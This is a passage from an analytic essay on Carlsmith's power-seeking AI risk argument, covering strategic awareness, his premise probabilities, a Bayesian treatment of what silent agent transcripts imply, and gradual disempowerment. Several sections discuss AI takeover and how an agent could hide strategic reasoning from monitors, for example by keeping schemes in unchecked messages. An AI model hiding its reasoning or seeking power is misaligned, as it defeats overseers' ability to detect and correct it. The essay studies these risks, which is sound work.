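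So the use reading fits his text best, as long as we don't insist on any particular mechanism. It also fits *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, where strategic awareness lets a system recognise paths to takeover, and their benefits, while it searches for plans.

Carlsmith's version is slightly weaker than the one above. The system must plan with models that cover the effects of power, but those effects need not influence any particular choice. In a footnote to his 2025 essay, he allows that an agent could have the awareness it would need to go rogue without ever considering doing so. The adviser would therefore qualify if it planned its office work with the same broad picture of the world that it uses to answer questions, but not if its office routines drew on a separate store of knowledge.

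The tracking reading makes the premise trivial, although it is the easiest reading to check. Any system that disempowered humanity by gathering useful resources would count as strategically aware just for having done so. The claim that disempowerment requires strategic awareness could then never be false, and we could learn nothing about planning from it.

A defender of the tracking reading can reply that a system tracks the usefulness of power only if its behavior adjusts when that usefulness changes. Ivy gains light by climbing a wall, but it would climb the same way a week before the wall was demolished. The freight manager would also fail this test if it kept buying warehouses after the government's announcement. With this requirement, the claim is no longer true by definition, since a trained policy might pass some of these tests without predicting anything.

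The reply works, but the tracking reading then loses its advantage, because nobody could apply it just by watching what a system ordinarily does. As the changes become more unusual, fewer systems will pass without predicting results, so a strict enough tracking reading would pick out nearly the same systems as the use reading.

### Carlsmith's probabilities

Carlsmith put these numbers on his six premises in April 2021, each assuming the ones before it.

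| Premise, in brief | Probability |
|---|---|
| APS systems become possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone | 40% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

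Multiplying them gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

or about 5 per cent. He called this estimate unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. In May 2022, he added a note saying that his estimates had shifted and that the total was now above 10 per cent, but he didn't give new figures for the separate premises.

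By November 2025, he was leaving Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology companies like Anthropic are building will destroy humanity's entire future. This estimate doesn't directly update his earlier one, because it has no 2070 deadline and isn't limited to the six premises.

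The 65 per cent covers advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness together, so his probability for strategically aware systems alone must have been at least that high. He based the 65 per cent mainly on his own forecast of AI progress, informed by research at Open Philanthropy and by expert opinion.

Some of that uncertainty has since gone. In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith judged that existing agents could already plan, act on their plans, stick to them and care about outcomes, "at least in weak forms". He was less sure whether they consider plans for going rogue, or care about outcomes far enough in the future to make gaining power worthwhile. The remaining doubt is therefore closely related to strategic awareness, though a system could have that awareness and never consider going rogue.

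A route to power through habit wouldn't make strategically aware systems any easier to build. What it would change is how much we can infer from an agent's success. Suppose, purely for illustration, that half of all business agents are strategically aware and that 30 per cent of the aware ones gain great influence within a year. If no unaware agent can do this, then any agent that does it must be aware. But if 10 per cent of unaware agents also manage it, the probability that a successful agent is aware is only

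0.5 × 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.75

People who believe that power requires planning will therefore see planners behind successes that others would put down to practice.

### What silence is worth

An agent's transcripts raise the opposite problem, because they may contain no strategic reasoning at all. Every number in the following example is invented.

Let A mean that an agent is strategically aware and S that its transcripts are silent about strategy. Before anyone reads them, the probability of A is 50 per cent. If the agent is unaware, they will be silent with probability 95 per cent. The other 5 per cent allows for an agent that repeats strategic talk from its training text without using it. Bayes's rule then gives the probability that a silent agent is aware:

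P(A | S) = P(S | A) × P(A) / [P(S | A) × P(A) + P(S | not A) × P(not A)]

The result depends on how often an aware agent would be silent. If the probability is 10 per cent,

P(A | S) = 0.10 × 0.5 / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 0.10

If it is 70 per cent,

P(A | S) = 0.70 × 0.5 / (0.70 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 0.42

The lower figure might be appropriate for a scheme so long and unfamiliar that the agent has to write it down where investigators will read it. The higher figure might be appropriate for a simple scheme that the agent can work out within a few forward passes, or for one it keeps in messages nobody checks.

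Now let C mean that the agent causes a catastrophe. Silence changes the risk as follows:

P(C | S) = P(A | S) × P(C | A) + P(not A | S) × P(C | not A)

Suppose that P(C | A) is 20 per cent, and that P(C | not A) is zero if habit can't cause a catastrophe and 5 per cent if it can.

| | Habit can't cause a catastrophe | Habit can, with probability 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading the transcripts | 10% | 12.5% |
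| After silence, if aware agents are silent 10% of the time | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| After silence, if aware agents are silent 70% of the time | 8.5% | 11.4% |

In the best case for reading transcripts, finding no sign of strategic awareness cuts the risk by about four-fifths if trained habits are harmless, but by only about half if they aren't. The risk from planning falls from 10 to 1.9 percentage points in both cases. If habits can be dangerous, the risk from them rises from 2.5 to about 4.5 points, because the lack of signs makes it more likely that the agent is unaware. Habit then accounts for 70 per cent of the remaining risk, and even conclusive proof that the agent was unaware would leave a risk of 5 per cent.

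This result depends heavily on the 5 per cent figure, for which there is no good evidence. No habitual system has come anywhere near disempowering humanity. If the figure were 0.5 per cent and aware agents were silent 10 per cent of the time, silence would cut the risk from 10.25 to about 2.4 per cent. Silent transcripts would then be nearly as reassuring as they would be if habit were harmless.

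The formula also assumes that silent aware agents are no more dangerous than aware agents that write out their strategic reasoning. This may understate the risk, since an agent that hides its reasoning is probably more dangerous than one that writes it openly. If silent aware agents caused a catastrophe 40 per cent of the time instead of 20, the 1.9 per cent in the table would double.

Reading more transcripts may not help much either. If an aware agent had an independent 70 per cent chance of silence on each task, ten silent tasks would lower the probability of awareness to about 5 per cent. But the 70 per cent might instead be the share of aware agents that never write such reasoning on any task, in which case silent transcripts after the first would add no evidence and the probability would stay at 42 per cent.

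### Risk outside the six premises

Multiplying the six probabilities leaves out any catastrophe caused by systems that lack planning or strategic awareness. Carlsmith describes his estimates as lower bounds, and his examples of what they miss include a system that seeks power without being an APS system. He would add perhaps one or two percentage points for all such cases together.

His own figures show how much room there is for more. He gave a 35 per cent chance that APS systems would not be feasible by 2070. He also thought that, if they were feasible, there was a 20 per cent chance that people would lack strong incentives to build them, mainly because planning and strategic awareness might turn out not to be very useful. Together these make up

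0.35 + 0.65 × 0.20 = 0.48

or 48 per cent of the possibilities. If the invented 5 per cent risk from habit applied to all of them, it would add 2.4 percentage points, nearly half of his original total. But in many of the cases where APS systems aren't feasible, AI will simply be too weak to threaten anyone. Applied only to the 13 per cent where APS systems are feasible but people have little reason to build them, the habitual route would add about 0.65 points.

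These additions are small, but they matter for Carlsmith's claim that he would feel "a *lot* less worried", at least for the next half-century, if he learned that one of his premises was false. Whether he should feel that way depends on why the premise was false. If the first premise failed because machines couldn't match the best people at science, business or politics, that would be good news on any view. If it failed only because very capable machines worked by habit, we would first need to know how much power-seeking trained habits can produce.

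Training might also produce something between habit and planning, a system that wants power for its own sake, as Turner suggests. Such a system could plan carefully to gain power without considering what the power would allow it to do, much as a miser saves money. In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith calls this a real possibility but sets it aside because it depends on what training happens to instil, not on the usefulness of power for almost any goal. He expects such a system would also want power as a means to more power, which would require some strategic awareness.

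### Disempowerment that no AI system seeks

Humanity might also be disempowered without any AI system seeking power, whether from habit or by design. Carlsmith's estimate leaves these cases out explicitly.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people to work in them. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumers account for around 70 per cent of spending. Someone can buy coffee every morning because they earn money and many other people earn a living by supplying it.

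If AI does most of the work, people will no longer earn that money through wages. Firms that keep humans in charge of decisions will lose to faster competitors that don't. States funded by taxes on AI companies will have less reason to listen to citizens whose work they no longer need. Companies can use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more automation, which will make them even richer. Each change makes the others harder to reverse.

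In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay rich through investments or government payments, but the economy gradually stops responding to what they want. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. Either outcome would count as disempowerment if it were permanent and affected nearly everyone.

Gradual loss of control doesn't require a strategically aware machine. An accounting program that replaces a clerk contributes to it just by being cheaper. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk that arises from many agents, with no single agent bringing about a defining event. But the process still involves plenty of human planning. Executives decide to automate and lobby for favourable laws, and some of them want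 power, though they don't intend the overall result.

The argument is about incentives, and nobody has observed an economy that doesn't need human work. It also assumes that machines will become better than people at nearly everything. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies uninterrupted technical progress as an assumption that accounts of gradual disempowerment share. If progress stalled while people were still essential to important kinds of work, they would keep some bargaining power.

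*Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a case closer to Carlsmith's. People hand control of power grids, finance and other vital systems to AI because it does the work better. In the essay's example, AI has raised the number of lives a hospital saves each week from 100 to 200. Removing it would mean 100 more deaths a week, so the hospital keeps it, and each better version is harder to give up. The AI systems don't have to seize control, but the catastrophe comes when they use their position for goals of their own, so that last step may still require strategic awareness.

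People can also supply the strategy. An intelligence agency might use a very capable system to break into foreign networks and sway elections, with officers deciding what to attack and when to hide. The system could work entirely from trained skill while a few people took power from everyone else. Carlsmith's estimate excludes this case too, because it doesn't cover AI that empowers the wrong people.

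Monitoring for strategic reasoning would give little warning of gradual disempowerment. The accounting program's transcripts would show it doing the accounts correctly, as its employer asked. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that gradual disempowerment could happen even if every AI system did what its designers intended. They propose measuring how much influence people still have over the economy, culture and government.
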